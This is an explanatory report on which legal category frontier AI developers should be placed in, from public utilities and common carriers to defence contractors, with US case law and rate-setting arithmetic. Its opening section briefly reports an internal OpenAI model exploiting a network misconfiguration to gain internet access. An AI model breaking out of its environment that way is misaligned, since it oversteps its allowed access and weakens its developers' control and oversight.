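# Which legal category should frontier AI developers fall into for regulation

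## What a legal category does, and why AI developers are hard to place

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Governments that want to regulate these companies must decide which legal category they belong to, because the category determines which rules apply and who enforces them. Six existing categories come up most often: public utility, common carrier, platform, publisher, defence contractor and systemically important institution (a firm whose failure could damage the wider financial system). Some legislatures have begun to write a new category instead.

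### What frontier developers do

Developers start by training a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers using huge quantities of text and other material. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Frontier AI Regulation* that training a model simply to predict the next fragment of text gives it a surprisingly wide range of abilities. They define a frontier model as one that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. These abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them.

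Things can go wrong at this stage, before there are any customers. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, as Lorica recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Here a developer somewhat resembles a chemical plant, where the hazard exists before any product leaves the site.

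AI developers also sell to other businesses. According to Sacra, an investor research firm, software makers reach Anthropic's Claude models through the company's own application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They build the models into their own products or use them to run agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them each worth over $1 million a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. In this part of its business, a developer resembles a power company or a telephone network, because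 other firms build their services on the one it supplies.

Developers also deal directly with the public. OpenAI told reporters that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that over 100 million pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. A service that answers questions in its own words is somewhat like a publisher, one that passes on content from other people's websites is closer to a platform, and an agent that books a flight does a travel agent's job.

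Governments also buy the models, including for defence and intelligence work, which makes their developers defence suppliers, like the makers of aircraft and radar. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, defence and intelligence systems are the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm.

Finally, some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This is more like publishing a blueprint than running a service, because the developer cannot recall the copies. *Who Can Say No?* observes that public weights also leave a supervisor with no company to inspect from the inside.

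Many companies run several kinds of business, and the law can usually regulate each one separately. If a railway owns a newspaper, one set of rules governs the trains and another governs the newspaper. Frontier AI developers are harder to place because a single trained model may serve all of the developer's businesses at the same time. A rule about how the model behaves for one kind of customer can therefore change what every other customer gets.

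### The four parts of a legal category

A legal category is a status that brings a fixed set of consequences. For a city's taxi licence, the entry test, which decides who falls into the category, is whether someone carries passengers for hire. The duties are that the car must pass an inspection and the driver must have insurance and charge the metered fare. A licensing office is the supervisor, and the penalties range from a fine to the loss of the licence.

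An entry test has no effect unless duties follow from it, and without a supervisor, taxi drivers meet those duties only if they choose to. Most disputes, though, are over the entry test. Ride-hailing companies spent years telling cities that they sold software to drivers and did not run taxis. Where that argument succeeded, the taxi duties stopped applying to them even though no one had repealed those duties.

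In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telephones, traces this kind of licence back to 1552. That year, Parliament required licences for alehouses to control "abuses and disorders". Only licence holders could run an alehouse, and the licence made the landlord responsible for what went on inside, including how the drinkers behaved.

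The duties attached to a legal category can weaken while the status and the protection from competitors remain. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Its former chairman recalls that broadcast licences once came with expectations about fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences ended up mainly protecting the companies that held them. This is one insider's account, but it is a good reason not to judge a category by its name.

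### Duties before harm, liability after it

Duties differ in when they apply. Advance duties require a company to obtain a licence, test its product, admit inspectors or file reports before anything has gone wrong, as when a taxi must pass an annual inspection. Liability after harm works through lawsuits or fines once someone has been injured, as when a passenger sues after a crash.

Anderljung and colleagues propose regulating frontier AI almost entirely through duties that apply before any harm occurs. They want safety standards, and they want developers to register and report so that regulators know what is being developed. The enforcement tools they consider range from voluntary certification, through a supervisor with power to punish, to a state licence for releasing a frontier model or even developing one. Only licensing would let the state keep a company out of the business.

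It is therefore possible to support advance duties but reject licensing, as Brookings does. For example, any device that emits a radio signal has to meet FCC standards before it goes on sale, and this rule once applied to the toy Tickle Me Elmo. The standard limited the interference the toy could cause, but the manufacturer chose the design and didn't need the FCC's permission to go into the toy business.

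Liability after harm requires less of the state because no agency has to understand the technology beforehand. A court looks at one injury with the facts in front of it, but it must decide who caused that injury. Lorica, who would rather govern AI through the existing law of each industry, still doubts that this will be simple, because when an application does damage, someone must separate a fault in the underlying model from a mistake by the company that built on it. Compulsory insurance is also difficult, since insurers price a risk from past losses and there are few from AI. And no court can collect more than a company has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less where the possible harm is largest.

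The line between the two is less sharp in practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, not merely by common industry practice. A voluntary framework, such as the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, could therefore carry weight at trial even though no statute requires anyone to follow it. Courts would decide how much weight to give it. A developer that ignored the framework would break no rule at the time but might be held liable years later.

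### Three routes into a category

A business does not usually get to choose its legal category. A court can assign one when somebody sues, by asking which familiar trade the new one most resembles. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes how Americans decided what counted as a public utility more by family resemblance than by checklist. Railways and electricity companies came to count this way, and at various times so did grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Reasoning by analogy can cover a technology that no legislator foresaw, but a company cannot be sure of its status until its case is decided, and the ruling settles only the point that the parties argued about.

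A second route is designation, in which an agency formally places a named firm in a category. In US finance, for example, a council of regulators can vote to put a particular company under stricter supervision. Designation can be quick and can take account of one firm's circumstances. But a statute must give the agency this power, the firm can challenge the decision in court, and later officials may undo it.

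The remaining route is for a legislature to write a definition. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists elements drafters can use, including a model's technical inputs, measures of its capabilities and the setting in which people use it. The most common choice, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, is a compute threshold, meaning a set amount of computation used in training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models. It also says a broad definition burdens harmless models, while a narrow one leaves out dangerous ones.

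Good definitions are hard to write even when people agree on the aim. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was not precise enough to use in regulation. Lorica raises the same problem with proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of developing better AI. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline would break the pause. One way to avoid such questions is entity-based regulation, which is based on features of the company rather than on its models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends it for frontier AI and notes that the United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change so fast.

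The routes often combine. A legislature passes a loosely worded statute, an agency decides that the statute covers a new business, and a court then rules on whether the agency read it correctly.

### Several statuses at once

A company can have several legal statuses at once, as Anthropic does. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before it first sells shares to the public. The cover lists the company under industry code 7372, "Prepackaged Software", which OSHA's *Description for 7372* defines as the design and production of packaged computer programs, such as operating systems and applications. The code classifies companies and imposes no safety duties.

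Other entries on the same cover have more legal effect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. It has applied to list on Nasdaq, whose rules class it as a "controlled company" because a single share held for its founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each status has its own entry test and consequences, and all of them apply at once, but none sets out what the company must do before it releases a model.

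A legal status can also apply to one activity rather than a whole business. A supermarket with a pharmacy counter needs a licence for the medicines, which doesn't affect its vegetable sales. Regulators could divide responsibility between an AI developer and its customers in a similar way. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) proposes that regulators treat who may release a dangerous capability separately from who may authorise a particular action inside a business that uses the model. The developer would be responsible for the first decision, and the customer would be mostly responsible for the second. It might then be better to ask whether a developer's API is a utility than whether the whole company is.

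### The problem behind each category

Lawmakers and judges made each of the six categories to deal with a particular trouble, and the duties still carry the marks of it.

Public utilities are regulated because a company that controls the only practical supply of something essential can overcharge, neglect the service or leave some districts without any. The usual remedy in the United States is a state commission. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* describes how these commissions set the prices utilities may charge, approve their upgrades and make rules for how they operate.

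Common carriage overlaps with this, but its focus is on requiring companies such as railways and telephone companies to serve all comers on equal terms. The blog post *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026) proposes applying the telephone companies' bargain to large language models. Those companies could earn a profit on their networks but could not decide who made lawful calls or what services others built on top.

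Platform law addresses whether a service should be liable, along with the author, for content a user posts, such as a libel. Publisher law concerns a firm's own speech. Publishers choose their words and can be sued over them, and in the United States the First Amendment limits what the government may do to stop them. A chatbot's reply does not fit neatly into either category, because the model composed it in response to a user's question and nobody at the developer read it before it appeared.

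Defence contracting grew out of the military's need for things that ordinary markets may not supply with the secrecy and guaranteed delivery it requires. The government therefore regulates its suppliers largely through the conditions it writes into contracts.

The legal category of systemically important institutions exists because one bank's collapse can bring down others that lent to it or hold the same assets. Supervisors therefore watch the whole system as well as each firm. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies this idea to frontier AI and proposes an early-warning system for risks that build up across several developers. The paper describes a design but reports no experiments, so the premise that trouble spreads between developers as it does between banks still needs evidence.

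## Public utilities: control of entry, price and quality

A public utility provides an essential service under public control of entry, price and quality. This category gives the state more say over a company's ordinary operations than any other on the list. A commission may decide whether the company can open, what it can charge and when it can stop serving a district.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that OpenAI's chief executive foresaw intelligence as "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would buy from OpenAI on a meter. He was speaking in March 2026 at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. His remark describes a way to bill customers, but in law metering matters less than who sets the price per unit.

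### From grain elevators to milk

The American entry test comes from a dispute about storing grain. In the 1870s seven or eight western states sent their grain to Chicago, where elevators unloaded it from railway cars, stored it and loaded it onto ships bound for the east. An Illinois law of 1871 required elevators in big cities to get a licence, publish their rates every January and charge every customer the same. It also capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. Munn and Scott, who ran the Northwestern Elevator, had no licence and charged more than the cap. After a court fined them $100, they argued that Illinois had deprived them of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

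In *Munn v. Illinois*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state law capping the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses could charge for storage. The warehouse owners lost by seven votes to two in March 1877, according to Oxford University Press. The Court drew on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that the owner of the only wharf in a port could not charge whatever he liked. It held that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the community at large. Chicago had fourteen of these warehouses, but nine firms controlled them and agreed their prices each year, which the Court thought could amount to a "virtual" monopoly. The Court also said it did not matter that nobody had passed a law quite like this before, because the business itself was new.

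Over the next decades the U.S. Supreme Court read *Munn* more and more narrowly. In *Wolff Packing* (1923), a case about a Kansas meat packer, the Court asked whether the public had become "peculiarly dependent" on the business. In *Tyson v. Banton* (1927), a case about New York's 1922 cap on the mark-up for resold theatre tickets, it held that a legislature could not make a trade affect the public interest just by declaring that it did.

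The case from this period most relevant to AI is *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had declared ice-making a public business, and its commission could refuse a licence wherever existing plants met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued to stop Liebmann from opening a plant without one. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. The majority reasoned that even if ice was indispensable, so were food and clothing, and that households with gas or electricity could now make their own ice. It added that the licence requirement tended to create a monopoly rather than restrain one. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that where most of the cost lies in the plant, splitting customers among several plants can raise the cost of serving each customer.

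Two years later the Court largely stopped enforcing this boundary. New York had set a minimum shop price of nine cents for a quart of milk to keep dairy farmers in business during the Depression. Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the milk trade was neither a utility nor a monopoly, but upheld his conviction. It held that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". It cited an earlier North Dakota case in which it had allowed price control over grain elevators even though about six hundred of them stood along a single railway. A state could fix prices as long as the rule was not arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a legitimate aim. The decision, which FindLaw notes was five to four, has lasted.

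An American legislature could therefore control the price of AI without first proving that the developers were monopolists, or even utilities. It could not set a price so low that it amounted to confiscation, but the decision would otherwise be mostly its own. No legislature has yet set AI prices, and the state laws on frontier AI passed so far do not limit the number of developers either. The traditional features of a utility still matter as evidence of whether regulating developers this way would be sensible.

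### How far frontier models fit

According to Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, utilities tend to be inputs to other activities, to be services rather than goods, and to have some feature that limits competition.

Frontier models are clearly inputs. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and they mostly buy the models to build something else with them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as fast becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, with adoption outrunning the safeguards. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) calls AI "essential infrastructure, like electricity and the internet", though Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone who builds it. But being an input is not enough by itself to justify utility regulation, since steel goes into almost everything and the United States does not regulate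 steel mills that way.

Customers can stockpile steel or buy it second-hand, but they can't stockpile telephone calls. Sitaraman argues that this gives the provider of a service a power over its users that the seller of a good lacks. A model that customers reach through an API is like a service in this respect, because the developer can change it, raise its price or cut off access. An open-weight model is closer to a good, because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind about releasing them. A developer may therefore resemble a utility when it provides one of its models but not when it provides another.

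The evidence on competition is more mixed. Sitaraman counts four things that can limit it:

- a natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one or a few firms can efficiently serve the whole market;
- network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it;
- a functional monopoly, where a customer is stuck with one supplier, often because switching costs too much;
- interconnection, where firms have to link up with each other, as national postal services do.

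Developers must spend a great deal on training a frontier model before it has any customers, which favours a small number of large firms. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, infer that there may be room for only a few foundation models (large general models that others build on) for each kind of use. That would still not be a monopoly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard for the same customers.

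Network effects exist where users' data improves the model, but they are weaker than in telephony, where a phone is useless unless other people have one. Switching costs vary by customer. A software firm can often send its requests to a different developer after some retesting. Leaving is harder for a bank that has given one developer's agents access to its records and designed its procedures around how those agents work. Interconnection hardly applies, since Claude users do not need a link to ChatGPT users.

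A closed frontier model therefore resembles a utility most in what people use it for and least in the market where they buy it. The market difference matters because utility law's remedies mostly address how a supplier behaves when customers have no alternative supplier.

### Licences, continuity and separation

Oklahoma's licence for ice-makers depended partly on whether the district needed another supplier, unlike the alehouse licence of 1552. A commission that applied the same test to AI would have to decide whether the country needed a fifth or sixth frontier developer.

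Brandeis's argument about waste has some force here, because several companies now spend billions of dollars each on training models that do similar things. The majority's answer in the ice case also has force, because competition is the main reason AI prices keep falling, and a licence of this kind would protect the companies already in the market. A test of public need does not select the careful developers, though someone who worries about a race between developers might welcome having fewer of them.

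A licensed utility has a duty to serve, which includes the duty of equal service that common carriers also have. Utilities usually must also maintain enough capacity to meet demand and get permission before they withdraw a service. AI developers regularly retire old models. A hospital that has spent months checking how one model processes its patients' notes must then repeat the work on the replacement, so it would benefit from a duty of continuity.

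The same duty could be dangerous, because a developer that discovers its model can help someone make a weapon may need to withdraw it within hours, without waiting for a hearing. Lawmakers could write an exception for safety, but the commission would then have to determine whether a company withdrew a model because it was hazardous or because it was unprofitable.

The quality of an AI service is also harder to supervise than that of electricity. Illinois inspected and graded grain, and a modern commission can count power cuts and measure voltage. It could count an AI service's outages just as easily. But a new version of a model can be better at writing code and worse at summarising a contract, and an inspector would have to choose which of these to measure.

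Narechania and Sitaraman think poor quality often results from weak competition. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis program that dominates its market because its maker controls the underlying data. The maker could raise the price and spend less on accuracy, since hospitals would have no reasonable alternative. More competition might solve this problem without any inspector, though Narechania and Sitaraman do not promise that it would.

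They favour separation most, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway could not favour its own coal over a rival's. Public policy had already kept railways out of Chicago's grain elevator business by the time of *Munn*. Separation is easy to enforce by the standards of utility law, because an inspector has to find out only whether a railway owns a coal mine, whereas policing equal treatment requires studying prices, delivery times and technical quality.

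### Setting the price

When a commission controls a utility's prices, it usually starts with the total that the company may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue = operating costs + allowed return × (plant value − accumulated depreciation)

The plant value is what the company paid for its equipment. Customers repay part of that price each year as the equipment ages. This part is called depreciation, and the current year's share is included in operating costs. The company earns its return on the part customers have not yet repaid. The commission fixes the total, then divides it among the customers to get a price per unit.

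A hypothetical company's plant cost $40 billion, and customers have repaid $10 billion of that so far. The commission allows a 9% return on the remaining $30 billion, or $2.7 billion a year. With yearly costs of $15 billion, the company may collect $17.7 billion a year.

How long the plant lasts makes a great difference. Suppose a company's plant is either power lines that last forty years or chips that last about four, with everything else the same. In both cases, the company writes off the price in equal yearly amounts over the plant's life.

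| | Power lines (40 years) | Chips (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the plant when customers have repaid $10bn | 10 years | 1 year |
| Depreciation this year | $1bn | $10bn |
| Other yearly costs | $14bn | $14bn |
| Return at 9% on $30bn | $2.7bn | $2.7bn |
| Revenue allowed | $17.7bn | $26.7bn |

Arguments before a commission about power lines are mostly over the percentage return, but with chips they would be mostly over how long the equipment will last. If the commission decided on six years instead of four, the yearly depreciation would drop from $10 billion to about $6.7 billion, a difference larger than the company's entire return. If it decided on ten years and the chips were obsolete after four, $24 billion of their cost would not yet have been recovered, and either later customers would pay it or investors would lose it.

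Training costs raise a similar difficulty. A commission could treat a finished model as plant, which would earn the developer a return over several years, or as an operating cost, which customers would repay at once. Power companies have no expense quite like this, because a model may last even less time than the chips that trained it.

A price ceiling would also go out of date quickly, because AI is getting cheaper so fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a job that costs a dollar in January costs about 28 cents in July and 8 cents the following January. American utility commissions often take most of a year to decide a rate. A ceiling based on costs from a year earlier would be about 13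 times the going price when it took effect, too high to protect customers.

The company could not rely on the arrangement either. The formula sets how much it may collect, but that allowance is worth little if customers can get the same capability elsewhere for a thirteenth of the price. To raise the same revenue from that capability a year later, the company would have to sell thirteen times as much. Commissions have tended to control price and entry together partly because they cannot keep a promise to repay forty years of investment if a cheaper rival can take the customers in year two.

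Epoch AI's figure measures the price of a fixed level of capability, but many customers want the newest model, whose price need not fall. A commission could regulate that price instead, but it would have to assess a new product every few months. It could also use a formula that lowers the price cap automatically. When Britain privatised its telephone company in 1984, it limited annual increases in regulated prices to inflation minus three percentage points. A formula that kept pace with AI would have to cut prices by 92% a year.

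Price control of this kind also gives a company a reason to build too much plant, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962, because its profit depends on the plant's value. Suppose investors would accept a 7% return and the commission allows 9%. Every extra dollar of plant then earns shareholders two cents a year more than they needed. An unnecessary $10 billion data centre would earn them an extra $200 million in its first year, and customers would pay for the whole building. In Averch and Johnson's model, the company ends up with more equipment and fewer workers than the cheapest way of doing the job would require.

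A utility has this incentive to overbuild only if the commission allows a higher return than investors require. If the allowed return is lower than that, the company will want to build too little. Commissions can also limit overbuilding by refusing to count plant that was imprudent or is unused. Economists who looked for this effect in American power companies got mixed results, so it is better to treat it as a risk than as a certainty.

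The risk of overbuilding would be hard to contain in AI. A commission can compare a proposed power station with decades of records on a region's electricity use. It has no similar records for judging whether a developer will need another million chips in two years, and the developer's own engineers may not know. Anthropic made vast commitments to buy computing power without a regulator guaranteeing a return. If those commitments turn out to be too large, its investors bear most of the loss. Under the utility formula, customers could pay for much of it through their bills.

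### Regulating one layer at a time

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, the cloud data centres that house them, models, and the applications that most people see. A request to ChatGPT uses all four. They suggest different regulatory tools for each layer, with price-setting only one of the options, and do not propose to regulate every AI company like a power company.

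The case for regulation is strongest near the bottom of the AI supply chain, in chips and cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured them, and that only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines needed to print the smallest chips. Their figures mostly date from 2021 to 2023. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ali, 2025) gives a somewhat later estimate for cloud computing, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding roughly two-thirds of the market. Cloud customers find it hard to leave. Some providers charge fees for taking data out, and some businesses have said that even a 20% discount elsewhere would not persuade them to move.

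All three of these cloud companies also have an interest in AI models, which gives them a motive to favour some customers over others. Ali describes preferential access to computing power and exclusive agreements that keep new competitors out. Narechania and Sitaraman want the law to separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so that cloud providers would sell computing power to any customer, much as power companies sell electricity. Failing that, they would let the companies stay in both businesses but require open access and published, uniform prices. They would also make it easier to switch clouds, and they suggest a publicly owned cloud as an alternative to the big three.

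One proposal would require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Developers of foundation models could face a similar rule for their APIs, and a common technical standard would let an application switch from one developer's model to another's. Applications need this kind of regulation least, because new ones appear all the time.

This approach would protect a frontier developer at one layer and regulate it at another. Anthropic would be protected as a customer when it rents computing power from Google, which has rival models of its own, and regulated as a supplier when it sells access to Claude. Google supplies computing power, develops its own models and designs chips, so separation would change its business far more than Anthropic's, even though both companies train frontier models.

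Narechania and Sitaraman argue that utility regulation can keep up with AI because the industry's structure changes more slowly than its products. New models arrive every few months, but they still run on chips in the data centres of a few large companies. Suing over each abuse under antitrust law would be slower, since a case can take years and covers only the companies in it. Their argument supports separating businesses or requiring equal access, but not the pricing formula, because only the formula depends on current costs.

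Open-weight models present a more serious challenge. A company that can run a capable model itself is in much the same position as the Oklahoma household with an ice-making machine, and needs less protection from the big suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will increase competition as much as their supporters hope. Licences sometimes forbid using a model to compete with its maker, and large companies have benefited from open software before. Giving away Android helped Google become one of only two serious suppliers of mobile operating systems.

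Their best point is that an open model still needs chips and a data centre to run on. Similarly, a household with an ice machine no longer needed the ice company but still needed the electric company. On that view, competition between models, open or closed, weakens the case for treating model developers as utilities but barely weakens the case for regulating the cloud.

### Capture, and the dangers a price cap cannot reach

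Utility regulation has long had a reputation for being influenced by the companies it regulates. In the ice case, for example, the established ice company, rather than the state of Oklahoma, sued Liebmann and used the public's licensing rules to keep a competitor out. Sitaraman notes that some people call the whole field "antimonopoly" while others attribute it to "regulatory capture", and he explains the confusion by the field's many aims. Some of its rules restrain companies and others help them grow, so it isn't surprising that companies sometimes ask for regulation.

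The risk of capture depends on the tool. To set a price for AI, a commission would have to know how long chips last, what a training run ought to cost and how much demand to expect, and most of that information would come from the developer. Separation requires far less of it, so companies have fewer chances to shape the result. Narechania and Sitaraman also point out that doing nothing has political drawbacks, because it gives the largest companies time to entrench their power. That is a fair argument for acting early, but acting early would not stop a commission from growing too close to the handful of companies it regulates.

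The final difficulty is that utility law was designed to stop companies from overcharging or neglecting customers, while much of the pressure to regulate frontier developers comes from fear of what their models can do. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens its case with OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A lower price would put such a model within reach of more people without making it safer, and a duty to serve might make it harder to refuse dangerous users. Narechania and Sitaraman do not claim to solve this problem, and state that their subject is market concentration and its harms.

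Utility status could still be combined with separate safety rules. In many American states, one body approves the price of electricity from a nuclear plant, while a federal regulator decides whether the reactor is safe to run. Because nearly every user depends on a few cloud companies and model developers, Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that the law could improve safety by requiring a licence for anyone who uses their services, or by holding the companies liable for what their customers do. They acknowledge that such checks might make it harder for new companies to enter the market, which is the problem their other proposals are meant to solve.

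## Common carriers: the duty to serve everyone equally

The common carrier's duty to serve everyone on equal terms is far older than the utility commission. The first reported English case, from 1348, involved a ferryman, and by the seventeenth century innkeepers and farriers had the same duty. For AI, this duty has a practical advantage over a price cap, because a regulator can check whether two customers got the same terms without working out what the service should cost. The drawback is that AI developers refuse some requests and customers for safety reasons, which a carrier has limited freedom to do.

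### Two tests for who is a carrier

Whether a business is a common carrier traditionally depends on how it behaves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces Ohio's test. A common carrier transports people or property for hire as its regular business, and it holds itself out as willing to serve every member of the public indifferently. A bus company meets both conditions, but a removal firm that picks its jobs one at a time fails the second, and lawyers call it a private carrier. In a 1976 case about mobile radio, a federal appeals court likewise held that a business is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether and on what terms to deal with a customer.

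This test gives a business some control over its status. A company that starts choosing its customers looks less like a common carrier, even though the customers it rejects may be the ones who most need legal protection.

The rival test is how much the public depends on the business, and it comes from the same idea as *Munn*, the grain elevator case. Under this test, a company with enough market power can owe carrier duties whatever it tells its customers. Scholars disagree about whether market power is necessary. The history of inns suggests it is not, since an innkeeper had to take in travellers even in a town with several inns.

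The two tests, holding oneself out to the public and having market power, can lead to opposite conclusions about an AI developer. A developer that sells model access to anyone with a credit card may meet the first test without having a monopoly. A developer with the only model capable of some task would have market power, but if it offered that model only to a few chosen partners, it would not be serving the public indifferently.

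### What a carrier owes and what it gets

A carrier must accept any customer who pays and follows its rules, charge reasonable rates and avoid unjust discrimination. It may treat customers differently if it has a good reason. A railway may charge more for a longer journey, and it may discount a full trainload if every shipper can get the same discount. It may not give one oil company a secret rebate. Sitaraman describes the aim as preventing discrimination between "similarly situated" users, so many disputes are about whether two customers are in the same situation.

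In return, a carrier is usually less responsible for what it carries. A railway must pay for goods it loses or breaks, but a telephone company is not liable for a fraud that two callers arrange on its lines, because it doesn't choose the callers or listen to them. The 2026 blog post that proposed common carriage for large language models was referring to the telephone company's arrangement.

Exchanging a duty of equal service for protection from liability suits AI models poorly, because a model generates its own words instead of transmitting a customer's, as a telephone does. If a developer had this protection, someone harmed by a bad answer could not sue the company best placed to prevent the next one. A legislature could avoid this by imposing the duty without granting the protection.

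### Justice Thomas, Florida and Texas

The recent interest in common carriage began with social media. In April 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ended *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a case about whether President Trump could block critics on Twitter, because it had become moot when he left office. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that result, but in an opinion no other justice joined, he saw a "fair argument" that some platforms were similar enough to common carriers to be regulated like them. They carry information between users and offer their services to the public, and some have a dominant market share.

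Thomas also gave reasons for doubt. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Thomas' Thought Experiment on Novel Issues With Social Media, Free Speech* notes that he acknowledged that platforms have First Amendment interests of their own and that not all of them have market power. *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, does not interpret him as saying that platforms were generally common carriers already.

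The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, objected that he had blurred the difference between a "dumb pipe", which transmits data without regard to its content, and a social media platform, which selects and arranges what people see. A duty not to discriminate could become a tool of censorship if governments applied it to that selection.

Conservative-led states nevertheless treated the opinion as a model for legislation, according to Truth on the Market's *NetChoice, Net Neutrality, and the Future of the First Amendment Online* (2022). Florida and Texas each passed a law in 2021 whose opening findings compared platforms to common carriers. Texas added that the largest platforms were common carriers because of their market dominance.

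Florida's law covered platforms with over $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates and from acting against a news organisation because of what it had published. Texas's law covered social media platforms with over 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Both laws required platforms to explain their removals to users.

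NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold, while another allowed the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set aside both rulings and sent the cases back.

The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, so the lower courts should have weighed the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. Instead, they had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also applied to direct messages, Gmail or Uber, or what would follow if they did.

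A majority did give the lower courts guidance. Justice Kagan wrote that a company that selects and arranges other people's speech is itself engaging in expression, even if it accepts nearly everything. Five justices concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the two main feeds, because a state may not change a private speaker's mix of views to get a better balance. Thomas, who did not join that opinion, called this guidance unnecessary to the decision.

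The majority did not decide whether a platform can be a common carrier. Justice Alito criticised the majority for ignoring the argument, and Justice Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own content standards. Justice Barrett wondered whether any human being has made the choice that the First Amendment protects if a platform's owners tell a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines what is hateful.

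### Ohio v. Google

Ohio tried to get the same status from a court without passing a statute. On 8 June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, filed suit in Delaware County, asking the court to declare Google Search a common carrier, a public utility or both (Ohio Attorney General, *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief*, 2021).

Yost's main complaint was that Google placed its own services, such as Google Flights, prominently on the results page and in attractive formats that competitors could not get. He said nearly two-thirds of Google searches in 2020 ended without the user leaving Google's own sites. He wanted an order giving competitors access to the same formats and did not ask for damages.

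Yost argued under the public-interest test that Google's methods had become a matter of public concern, citing its share of Ohio searches in 2020, which he put at over 88%. He supported the argument with quotations from Thomas's opinion, then two months old. He did not ask the court to reduce Google's dominance.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge James Schuck refused in late May 2022, according to The Times Leader (2025), although Jones Day (2025), a law firm that acted for Google, says it got the public utility claim dismissed. The carrier claim went ahead, which allowed both sides to collect documents and question witnesses. The ruling did not make Google a carrier, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

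On 15 August 2025 Schuck decided the case for Google without a trial. Schuck found that Google compiled a new page for each query but did not transport anything. Ohio conceded that the user's internet provider delivered the page. *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of the decision and harshly criticizes the lawsuit.

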